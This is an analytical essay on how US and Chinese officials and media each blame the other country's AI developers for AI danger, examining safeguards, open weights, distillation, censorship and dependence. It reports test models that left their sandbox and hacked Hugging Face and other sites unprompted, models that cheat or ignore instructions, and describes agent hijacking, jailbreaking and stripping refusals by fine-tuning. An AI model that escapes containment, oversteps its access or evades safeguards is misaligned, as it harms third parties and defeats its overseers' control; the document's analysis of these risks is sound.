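# How the United States and China each blame the other's AI developers for the danger of AI

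## Who is speaking, and about which danger

Officials in the United States and China, the world's two leading AI powers, each describe the other country's AI developers as a source of danger. American officials say that Chinese models are insecure, poorly safeguarded and politically controlled. Chinese officials and state media say that American companies race for profit and dominance and lose control of what they build. Both groups attribute the danger of AI to the conduct of the other country's developers or government, rather than to the technology or their own side's conduct.

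American and Chinese warnings about each other's AI can concern very different dangers. On 30 September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, presented his department's tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". In the announcement, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, he argued that the results showed the danger of relying on foreign AI. He was warning that the Chinese models might harm the people who used them. In July 2026, models that the American company OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, without anyone telling them to. State-led accounts on the Chinese microblogging site Weibo then promoted the hashtag "OpenAI lost control of its model", as the newsletter ChinaTalk reported.

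### Whose words count as official

In Washington, the president and the White House set the position, and the departments repeat it, sometimes word for word. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the department ordered its staff to write "super intelligence" in emails, speeches, websites and titles, following President Trump's change of terminology. American documents from late September 2026 onwards therefore often use "SI" where earlier ones use "AI".

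The most important department here is Commerce, because it houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Secretary Lutnick created it in 2025 out of the US AI Safety Institute, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* sets out its tasks. CAISI is to test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, compare American with "adversary" systems, and check the adversary systems for security holes, hidden backdoors and foreign influence. By October 2026 it had been renamed CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the old list of tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

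CAISI's measurements deserve more weight than a cabinet secretary's statements about them, because CAISI describes its method and another laboratory could try to repeat many of the measurements. But the centre is not neutral. The same list of tasks obliges it to guard American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation and to secure US dominance of international standards. It is also not well insulated from politics. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained to Lutnick that one head of CAISI had lost the post after four days and that the next had resigned after three months, and he asked about press reports of a block on publishing its assessments. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials of the centre would move to the White House. This doesn't make a measured success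 rate wrong, but it can affect which results the public sees.

The security agencies' views are harder to weigh because outsiders often learn of them second hand. Members of the U.S. Senate (2025) wrote to Lutnick that, according to press reports, US officials believed DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. This serious allegation came from unnamed officials and reached the letter through a journalist. A congressional letter shows only what its signatories believe and want answered, and it does not bind the administration. Khanna's letter attacks both the Commerce Department and Chinese AI within two pages.

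China also has many official voices, and foreign reporters often quote the wrong one. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) ranks them, drawing on Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, and Michael Swaine of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Miller's rule is that a statement's authority depends on the rank of whoever issues it. Speeches by top leaders and statements by ministry spokespeople therefore rank highest. Editorials in *People's Daily* also rank high because the paper speaks for the Communist Party's Central Committee. CSIS's *Original Source* describes it as the designated platform for the Party's official views.

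Articles under the byline "Zhong Sheng", a pen name that sounds like "voice of China" or "voice of the centre", rank lower. Swaine, who thought that the international staff of *People's Daily* wrote them, at first classed them as nearly authoritative, but later as a more prominent kind of non-authoritative source. Articles signed by individual scholars carry even less weight. A harsh tone is not a reliable sign of rank. 88 Bar's *Decoding the 'voice of China' through media reports*, an earlier version of the same guide, notes that Zhong Sheng's commentary on the United States was far more tempered than that of outside scholars.

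*Global Times*, a combative tabloid that foreign headlines often call "Chinese state media", ranks near the bottom. It began in 1993 under *People's Daily*, according to Lingua Sinica, a reference site on Chinese media. Miller nevertheless held that nothing in it is meaningfully authoritative, because it is a commercial paper and does not represent its parent. That may go slightly too far, since the propaganda system has used the paper to send deliberately vague signals, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing “Chicken Soup for the Soul”*. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss gave a more useful reading in an interview with The China Project, where she said that such outlets show the domestic pressure that the government is under and has chosen to allow. A *Global Times* article is decent evidence that Beijing tolerates a position, but weak evidence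 of a government decision.

Xinhua, the state news agency, also matters because other Chinese media may have to use its wording. The China Project cites a leaked order from January 2017, which was hard to authenticate, that told Chinese media to use only Xinhua's copy on relations with the United States.

China's ministries discuss AI in different tones, reflecting their divided authority over it. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo on how the two powers might tame AI, lists the cyberspace administration, the industry and science ministries and the state planning commission among the bodies that share authority, with no central body for AI safety above them. ChinaTalk observed that *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, covered the Hugging Face incident in strong but technical language. The Ministry of State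 Security, China's civilian intelligence service, was more dramatic, saying that the OpenAI model "went rogue and escaped", as translated by the newsletter Sinocism.

That text makes the same charge as the Weibo hashtags, but in a ministry's own name, so the theme is official even if nobody ordered the social media campaign. ChinaTalk rightly warned against treating the hashtags themselves as an instruction from Beijing, since Chinese media know that nationalism sells.

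Analysts at think tanks and universities are a separate group in both countries, and their arguments should be judged on their merits. In China, it can be hard to separate analysts from officials. One cybersecurity researcher whom *Science and Technology Daily* interviewed about the incident works at an institute affiliated with the industry ministry. A Shandong University professor's praise for Chinese open models reached the public through Xinhua, which chose whom to quote.

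Companies are a third group of speakers, and they have money at stake. After Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and others published an open letter on open source in July 2026, Forlini asked whether they were sincere in the headline of *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). Chinese firms also advertise, and the Beijing company Z.ai ranked its model GLM-5.2 roughly between two recent versions of the American company Anthropic's Claude Opus. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that the model scored significantly below an Opus version older than both on the centre's own software engineering test.

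### Four dangers in one word

Much of the quarrel turns on the word "unsafe", which covers at least four different things.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot reliably detect, stop or reverse. The Hugging Face incident is the clearest example. The models under test left their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and compromised another company's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), although nobody at OpenAI had asked them to.

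In misuse, a model does what a person tells it to do, and the person means harm. For example, someone might ask a model to turn a known flaw in a web browser into a working attack. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks of roughly this kind, and the model never refused. If a model would refuse a request, an attacker can try jailbreaking, which means wording the request so that the model answers anyway. A common method is to present the request as part of a story or claim a false professional purpose.

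A security weakness harms the user. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material read by an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email and a browser, so that the agent works for the attacker instead of its user. For example, if an office worker asks an agent to sort her inbox, hidden text in one message could make it send her passwords to a stranger. In CAISI's simulated tests, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The senators' letter raised a different risk to the user, that DeepSeek would pass people's data to the Chinese state. A company can avoid sending DeepSeek its data by running the model on its own machines, but the model is just as vulnerable to hijacking there.

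Political influence or censorship is another kind of danger. A student who asks a model about a disputed episode in Chinese history may receive the Party's version as settled fact, or no answer at all. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. This can happen without harm to any computer, and the model may be working exactly as its developer intended.

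Speakers on both sides slide between these dangers. Lutnick even argued that DeepSeek's technical weakness showed why foreign AI was dangerous. But part of that weakness was that DeepSeek's models solved fewer cyber tasks than the best American model, which if anything makes them less useful to a hacker. In his letter, Khanna asks in quick succession about propaganda, about the willingness of a Chinese model, Kimi K3 from the company Moonshot, to help with cyberattacks, and about reports that it had escaped a test environment. These are all fair questions, but answering one doesn't answer the others.

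The two governments often accuse each other of different dangers, so both accusations can be true. A DeepSeek agent can be easy to hijack while OpenAI's agents break out of their test environment. Judging which country's AI is more dangerous overall would require weighing hijacked agents against escaped ones, and neither government has offered a way to do that. A direct comparison is possible when both countries' models present the same danger, but it does not always favor either side. *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested would sometimes cheat to reach a goal. The think tank concluded that a model's country of origin is of little help in deciding how to govern it.

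The choice of what to test also shapes the evidence. CAISI's founding tasks explicitly cover cyberattacks, weapons, backdoors and foreign influence, but not loss of control. As expected, its reports on Chinese models focus mostly on safeguards, hijacking and propaganda. The centre has since widened its interests somewhat. For example, NIST lists a CAISI guide to handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems.

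### How models reach their users, and what guards them

Some of the difference between American and Chinese models comes from how companies release them. Anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. News reports often call these models "open source". A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or an authorised host, and users can reach it only through that service. Leading Chinese developers have favoured open weights, while the larger American companies generally keep their best models closed.

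The choice matters because protection comes at two levels. Model-level safeguards are refusals and other protective behaviors that the developer trains into the model, so anyone who downloads the model gets them too. System-level safeguards are the filters, classifiers and monitoring that a provider runs around the model on its own servers. A download does not include these, so anyone who hosts an open-weight model must add their own or go without. They can also remove the trained-in refusals by altering the model's parameters, a technique known as abliteration. CAISI therefore warns that users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well the model resists jailbreaking.

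System-level safeguards can also hinder defenders, because filters cannot easily distinguish them from attackers. ChinaTalk recounts that when Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July attack with closed commercial models, the details of the attack triggered those models' guardrails, so the staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead.

Distillation, another term that recurs in the dispute, means training one model on the outputs of another, for example by putting many thousands of questions to a rival's model and training one's own to imitate the answers. It lets a developer cheaply acquire abilities that somebody else paid to develop, which is why it appears in American complaints about intellectual property as well as in arguments about safety.

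### Why loss of control counts as a shared interest

Officials and analysts in both countries often treat loss of control differently from the other three dangers. The censorship that American officials call a defect is Chinese government policy, and a weakness in software used in one country may even help the other's intelligence services. It is much harder to see who gains from a system that nobody controls. Such a system can also reach any machine on the internet, so one that escapes its developers in either country can do damage in the other.

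The incidents of 2026 partly support this. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* notes that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal, so the harm had already crossed a border. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) points out that an American model attacked Hugging Face, an American company, which then turned to a Chinese model for help.

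Both governments have spoken of keeping AI under human control. In its account of the September 2026 summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the Chinese government affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, looking ahead to the next round of talks, spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

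Another reason for concern is how the other side would interpret an AI's actions. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it was unclear how either government would convince its rival that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents from one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other.

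## The American case that Chinese developers are the unsafe ones

The American case against Chinese AI is mostly about what hackers could do with Chinese models and what the Chinese government could do through them. Loss of control plays only a small part, although both governments have reason to fear it. No single document contains the whole case, but the strongest version runs as follows. Chinese developers give their models weaker safeguards than American developers do, then release the weights, so anyone can remove the safeguards that exist. They take much of their models' ability from American models by distillation, which copies the ability without the safeguards. They also answer to the Communist Party, which can use their models for censorship, influence and spying. A Chinese lead in AI would therefore be more dangerous than an American one.

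| Claim | Danger it concerns | Bearing on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models have weaker safeguards | Misuse; security weakness, where a model is easy to hijack | Slight: a model that refuses harmful requests can still act against its operators |
| Open release lets anyone remove safeguards | Misuse | Some: a developer cannot shut down a copy that misbehaves |
| Distillation copies ability without the protective work | Misuse; political influence, in the White House's version | Slight |
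| Developers answer to the Party | Political influence; security weakness | None |
| A Chinese lead would be more dangerous | Any of the four | Only if Chinese developers also control their systems less well |

Much of the American documents is about military use and economic dependence, which fit none of the four dangers. Both are worries about the power of the Chinese state and would remain even if Chinese models were secure, well guarded and politically neutral.

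In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for the government to evaluate the national security risks of frontier Chinese models. It also called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls, protective measures coordinated with allies, and preparation for AI incidents (Remler, 2026). In *Red Lines*, a report for the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Remler complains that by June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all of them weeks or months late.

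Remler proposes that the department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each release. Speed matters for an open-weight model because nobody can recall copies that people downloaded before a warning. Three days is probably enough to count refusals and run standard hacking tasks, but it is a short time to find a hidden flaw. The classified testing programme he separately proposes at the Department of Energy would suit that slower work better.

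### Weak safeguards that anyone can remove

The evidence for weak safeguards comes mainly from refusal tests, in which testers send a model harmful requests and count how often it refuses. Remler, who led AI policy in a State Department office before joining CNAS, cites results in which DeepSeek-R1 refused harmful requests about cyberattacks less than half as often as GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5. He calls capable Chinese models "recklessly permissive by default". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar charge about biological weapons. According to a lawmaker's summary of his testimony in a record from U.S. Congress (2025), DeepSeek-R1 answered questions about biological weapons with minimal refusal in Anthropic's own tests, even when the questioner was clearly malicious, while Claude refused. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so an outside test would be stronger evidence.

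Remler also reports that on one set of questions about harmful uses of biology, refusal rates in later releases fell from 98 percent to 6 percent for Tencent's models and from 96 percent to 7 percent for ByteDance's. He blames the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rates recovered only after public benchmarks had exposed the drop, so he infers that Chinese developers patch their models to match published scores. That may be right, but the recovery also means that published tests can make Chinese developers improve. Remler grants that Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking refuse harmful biological questions at high rates. His more damaging finding is that no Chinese developer's technical paper mentions testing for biological risks, which American developers' papers widely cover.

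A high refusal rate offers little protection once a model's weights are public, because an attacker can fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples) until it stops refusing. In a joint report of 20 November 2026, the House committees on Homeland Security and on China examined the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees reported that removing the model's safeguards cut its refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent, at an estimated cost of $4,400.

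Zhipu's model matters because of its hacking ability. In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the two chairmen cite an unnamed American developer's finding that the model could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) on its own. The developer judged it as capable at this as Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had kept out of general release. The chairmen add that NIST identified Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

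An American developer has a commercial interest in the comparison, and NIST's ranking does not confirm parity with Mythos Preview because it covers only open-weight models. The security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3, apparently the same model, had a real but inconsistent ability to carry out cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model.

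The chairmen offer South Korea as an early warning. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. Citing public reports, the chairmen write that the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for testing computer defences, powered by a DeepSeek model. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that a tool called Artex was involved in attacks on Korea's financial sector. Artex looks for weaknesses in web applications and then attacks them.

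In another campaign that October, a China-linked group used Artex, again mostly with DeepSeek, to target more than 200 organisations within two weeks. This too was misuse rather than loss of control. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, a security company that tracks the group, thought the main threat was the speed and scale of familiar methods, and that well-monitored organisations could still detect and stop such attacks.

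Attackers have used American closed models too. Remler cites a report by Anthropic that a hacker, probably Chinese, had used its model for an almost fully automated campaign. He argues that a company can watch its own service and close an account, but nobody can monitor or cut off a model that runs on the attacker's machine.

This is the best argument in the American case, but it counts against open-weight models in general. Remler concedes that American ones can lose their guardrails in the same way. The House chairmen nevertheless want more of them, and their first group of recommendations is about building an American open-weight alternative. If that alternative hacked as well as Zhipu's model, a criminal could strip its guardrails just as cheaply. American developers might test their models more carefully before release, but testing does not prevent anyone from fine-tuning them afterwards.

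Members of the Little Tech Association, a group of start-up founders, also argued that banning downloads of open models would not curb their spread and would weaken American start-ups, TechRadar reported. One founder, Suhail Doshi, warned that hundreds of companies would "instantly die". The founders have businesses to protect, but an American ban would not apply to a hacker abroad who already has the weights.

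Strict safeguards also have drawbacks. In July, closed models' guardrails hindered Hugging Face's own investigators. The financial analyst Shrenik Kothari said afterward that refusals by American models were creating an opening for competitors. He wanted companies to keep the safeguards but give trusted users controlled access to risky abilities, according to Aaj News' *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*.

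### Distillation and the missing guardrails

American critics accuse Chinese developers of theft through distillation, as well as carelessness. Just Security traces the accusation to 2024, when Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through the interface that lets programs query OpenAI's models. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, later claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled those models. OpenAI and Anthropic made accusations against Chinese companies early in 2026, and in April Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, did so in a memo.

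On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from US AI models since 2024. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction, which is a weaker charge than directing it.

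CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies alleged the companies had spread millions of requests across different accounts and platforms. The agencies accept that distillation is also a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. They object to extracting restricted abilities from someone else's model on an industrial scale.

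Kratsios connected distillation to safety in his memo by arguing that it can strip away guardrails that keep a model's outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Those guardrails concern political influence and would not stop anyone from building a weapon or breaking into a bank.

A broader version of the argument is that a model distilled from an American model's answers to programming questions learns to program but not which requests to refuse, because those answers contain few refusals. Distillation therefore makes it cheaper to build a capable model without safeguards, though the developer can still choose to add refusal training later.

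China's foreign ministry called the claims in the April memo "slander", according to an Ars Technica report relayed by 4o4-ai. The Chinese Embassy in Washington had said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, TechRadar reported. Neither statement addresses the specific allegations about accounts and queries.

The American side is also divided. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that Washington's plan would frighten China's laboratories. The House committees also cite a Forbes report, which they present as unconfirmed, that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese developers.

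### What the Party could ask of a developer

The political part of the case rests on Chinese law. Remler points to the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work. Rules from 2021 require Chinese companies to report security flaws to the authorities before disclosing them publicly, so the security services could learn how to attack a model before its users know it is vulnerable. Rules from 2023 require generative AI to reflect "socialist core values". Remler argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political freedom to refuse the Party.

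The evidence is strongest on political influence, because Chinese law openly requires it and testers can measure the result. CAISI has measured it, and its figures support the charge. The bias can also spread to products that others build on Chinese models. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, cites research by the China Media Project on a local-language chatbot in Uganda built by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen-3. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of the Ugandan government.

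The House Select Committee on China accused DeepSeek in 2025 of sending Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government classifies as a Chinese military company. Remler acknowledges that this spying risk does not arise when a business runs DeepSeek's model itself.

He replies that the political bias remains even in a local copy, and that code written for a start-up may later reach a defence contractor. He also cites CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on topics the Party considers sensitive. This is worrying for anyone who uses the model to write software, but it does not establish sabotage, because training for political obedience could damage a model's other behaviour by accident.

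Remler's argument about deliberate backdoors is weaker. He says they could appear in AI, citing techniques that researchers have demonstrated and evidence of backdoors in equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Chinese law lets Beijing demand a backdoor, and Huawei provides a precedent, but neither is evidence that a particular model has one.

The House committees warn that Chinese models may have security problems that ordinary evaluations do not detect. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) called this warning "a bit handwavy" and said it is probably true of any AI system, wherever its developers work. The precautions at the food delivery company DoorDash reassured him. DoorDash told the committees that it treats the models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks the model files for tampering.

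### Dependence and the comparison with Huawei

The committees' larger fear is dependence. They announced their findings under the headline "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models", in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). Their five findings follow the same line:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track.
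- Low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance drive the use, and no American open-weight model competes on price and performance.
- Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help to supply training data.
- Beijing spreads open-weight models deliberately to make other countries dependent, and has begun to collect on the investment.
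- The risks grow as the models become more capable, because their behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

Only the last finding is mainly about what the models themselves might do. Its heading mentions undetected differences in behaviour, which is the closest any of the five headings comes to describing loss of control.

According to Bot Mutiny, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the preceding year, and the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in a ranking the committees consulted. The rental platform Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen in customer support, where one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot. Price explains much of this adoption.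 Uren relays the committees' figure that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

The Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese AI models to Huawei's equipment. The House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company, threatened American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI models could be worse, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that do not disclose its origin.

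The chairmen have a point about tracing, since Anysphere's use of Moonshot's model became public only after an independent developer recognised it. But evidence from their own inquiry partly contradicts them on how hard removal is. DoorDash told the committees that it could take up to six months to replace one Chinese model it had built into a larger system, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. A carrier could not replace a radio mast that quickly. Beijing also cannot withdraw weights that an American company has already downloaded. It could withhold the next version, though, and the chairmen note reports that it has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

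The committees had also reached a conclusion by the time they opened the inquiry in April 2026. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) stated that the two companies' choice of "Chinese Communist AI models" threatened critical infrastructure. The companies' answers are therefore more useful evidence than the chairmen's conclusions.

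Most of the 12 recommendations follow from the fear of dependence. The chairmen want an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They would also stop agencies' cybersecurity grants from paying for such models and extend existing federal restrictions beyond DeepSeek (Yeni Şafak, *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*). They also want systematic evaluation of Chinese models, a task that the AI Action Plan set in July 2025 and that Congress was still demanding 16 months later.

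### Would a Chinese lead be worse?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has ranked China taking the lead in AI as a greater risk than AI safety problems. If he is right, slowing American companies down to make them safer could increase the overall danger by helping China catch up.

The best support for this view is the difference between the two political systems. An American company can refuse a government demand and go to court, but Remler argues that a Chinese company has no independent court to appeal to. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute think tank, told Congress that China was acquiring American AI capabilities illicitly and turning them to "authoritarian ends". An advanced AI that served a government with few legal limits could do great harm, first of all to Chinese citizens.

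But this argument is about who would command a powerful system, and it holds only if the system obeys. If the leading developer loses control of its AI, its home country's courts offer much less protection. Bessent's ranking therefore depends on American developers being able to control what they build, and comparing the two political systems cannot settle whether they can.

It is also unclear whether Beijing is in the race that Bessent fears. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the same congressional hearing that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. If he is right, there is less reason to worry about a sudden Chinese lead at the frontier and more reason to worry about the spread of cheap Chinese models abroad. Remler wants Washington to judge Chinese models by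 what they can do, regardless of who leads. His reasoning, which applies equally to American models, is that a model that can run a cyberattack alone is dangerous even if another model is better at it.

Remler's report, *Red Lines*, barely covers loss of control. He writes that uncontrolled autonomous behaviour may not be unique to Chinese systems, so he leaves it to a separate body of research except where weak safeguards make it worse. That is a reasonable limit for a report on China, but it means that *Red Lines* does not show whether Chinese developers are more likely than American ones to lose control of an AI. Proponents of the American case could cite some evidence on this point, since Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne.

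### Is Beijing's concern for safety only a performance?

Chinese leaders often speak of AI safety, but some Americans think they do not mean it. The Economist reported in May 2026 that the China analyst Ryan Fedasiuk regards Beijing's stated concern as performative. The claim supports the rest of the American case because, if it is true, talks with Beijing about safety would achieve little and could give China time to catch up.

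Remler similarly concludes that China's AI rules are an instrument of political control and "not about safety in the Western sense". Chinese regulators require developers to register public AI products and pass a security assessment, but they define safety broadly enough to include "challenges to existing social order". Chinese diplomats use the term "AI safety" abroad without defining it. Several Chinese developers have signed international commitments against biological misuse but, in his judgement, have put few if any safeguards in place. He calls those who want to cooperate with Beijing on shared risks "willfully ignorant" of the rules' political purpose.

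Events in August 2026 seemed to support his view. The Axios article *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Chinese laboratories were "forging ahead" and tuning open-weight models for cyber tasks, while some American laboratories slowed their releases because of security risks.

By late autumn, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, and Alibaba had withheld the weights of its latest flagship, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. China's commerce ministry had drafted an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models would soon be capable of real harm. Such restrictions make Chinese models less attractive to foreign users, who are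 drawn by open weights and strong performance.

Beijing's motives may still be mixed. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks cyber activity in the region, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees such abilities as strategic assets. A government might restrict their export to keep them for itself. But whatever the reason, a hacker abroad who cannot download the most dangerous model is worse off, so "performative" no longer describes what Chinese developers do, at least about misuse.

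On loss of control, Remler's own evidence counts against his conclusion. He describes a Party that tolerates no independent centre of power and wants AI to stay visible to the state and under its oversight. Such a Party has a strong reason to fear a system that nobody controls, even if it cares little about other kinds of safety.

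## The Chinese case that American companies are the reckless ones

Loss of control matters much more in the Chinese case against American companies than in the American case against Chinese ones, because American AI agents have broken out of a test and attacked another company. Chinese officials, newspapers and professors each supply part of the case. The strongest version is that American companies race one another for revenue and market share, and Washington declines to restrain them because it wants to stay ahead of China. Critics blame this race for the escape. They also argue that outsiders can't inspect the models, so the public has to trust the firms that lost control, and that Washington's export controls turn a problem both countries share into a contest.

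| Claim | Officials | State media | Scholars and analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies race for revenue and market share | Rarely, and without naming companies | Often | Yes |
| Washington declines to restrain them | Rarely | Mostly by quoting scholars | Yes |
| American agents have already escaped | Yes, the security ministry | Often | Yes, mostly as a technical problem |
| Outsiders cannot inspect closed models | Yes, in the official safety framework, which also faults open models | Yes | Yes |
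| Export controls turn a common problem into a contest | Yes, the security minister and the framework | Often | Yes |

The claims about escaped agents and export controls are therefore the most authoritative statements of Beijing's position. The claims about greed come mainly from newspapers and professors, but that doesn't make them less likely to be true.

### A race that Washington will not stop

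The professors make the argument about profit more carefully than the newspapers do. In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview on the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai said that American AI development aims at greater capability, global platforms and high returns on capital. She cited Stanford University's AI Index, which put American private AI investment in 2025 at about 23 times China's, but added that the figure leaves out Chinese state funds and so overstates the gap in total spending.

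Cai said that Republicans fear early regulation would make the United States lose to China, while Democrats fear that a lack of rules would cause social disorder. In her account, neither party questions whether to compete. That shared assumption explains more than greed does, because it also explains why a government that could restrain the companies chooses not to. It is consistent with Treasury Secretary Bessent's view that a Chinese lead is a greater concern than safety problems.

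Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told People's Daily Online (2026) that the United States relies on industry self-regulation to keep its technological lead. Trump's own remarks support this claim better than most Chinese commentary does. According to Rediff, he dismissed warnings about AI as a "global warming scam" in September 2026 and said the only guardrail it needed was a "strong and smart president".

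Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, interviewed for the same People's Daily Online article, said that American lobbying groups smear Chinese AI partly to protect American firms' market share. The article's example was Build American AI. According to the American journalist Taylor Lorenz, the organisation hired a marketing firm to run an influencer campaign praising American AI and presenting China's as a threat. Such a campaign is a good reason to distrust some of the accusers, but its claims could still be accurate, and it is not evidence of how carefully OpenAI runs its tests.

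### The "supervillain" and the "paradox"

Two of the best-known Chinese commentaries of that summer were more about American power than about American carelessness. On 21 July, Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, ran *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026), an English article by its staff reporters. The reporters were replying to Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who had called the United States the "superhero" of global AI and China the "supervillain".

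The reporters first complain about access to American models. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict Chinese users, while anyone can download Chinese open models. The US Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models on 12 June, and OpenAI reportedly released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" approved by the government. The reporters also object to military use, citing press reports that the National Security Agency used Anthropic's Mythos in offensive cyber missions and that the US military used an xAI model to help strike about 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

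These reports are serious if accurate, but none of them describes a loss of control, since the models were doing what the American government wanted. The reports express fear of the other country's state, much as American officials do when they warn about the Communist Party. They list no Chinese military uses of AI for comparison.

Their complaint about access also conflicts with the claim that Washington refuses to restrain its companies. A cautious government might well limit a model that is good at hacking to vetted users. The reporters instead see an attempt to hoard technology, and Washington may have had both motives. But Chinese critics can't fairly treat restrictions on American models as proof of hegemony and the lack of them as proof of recklessness unless they say what restraint they would accept.

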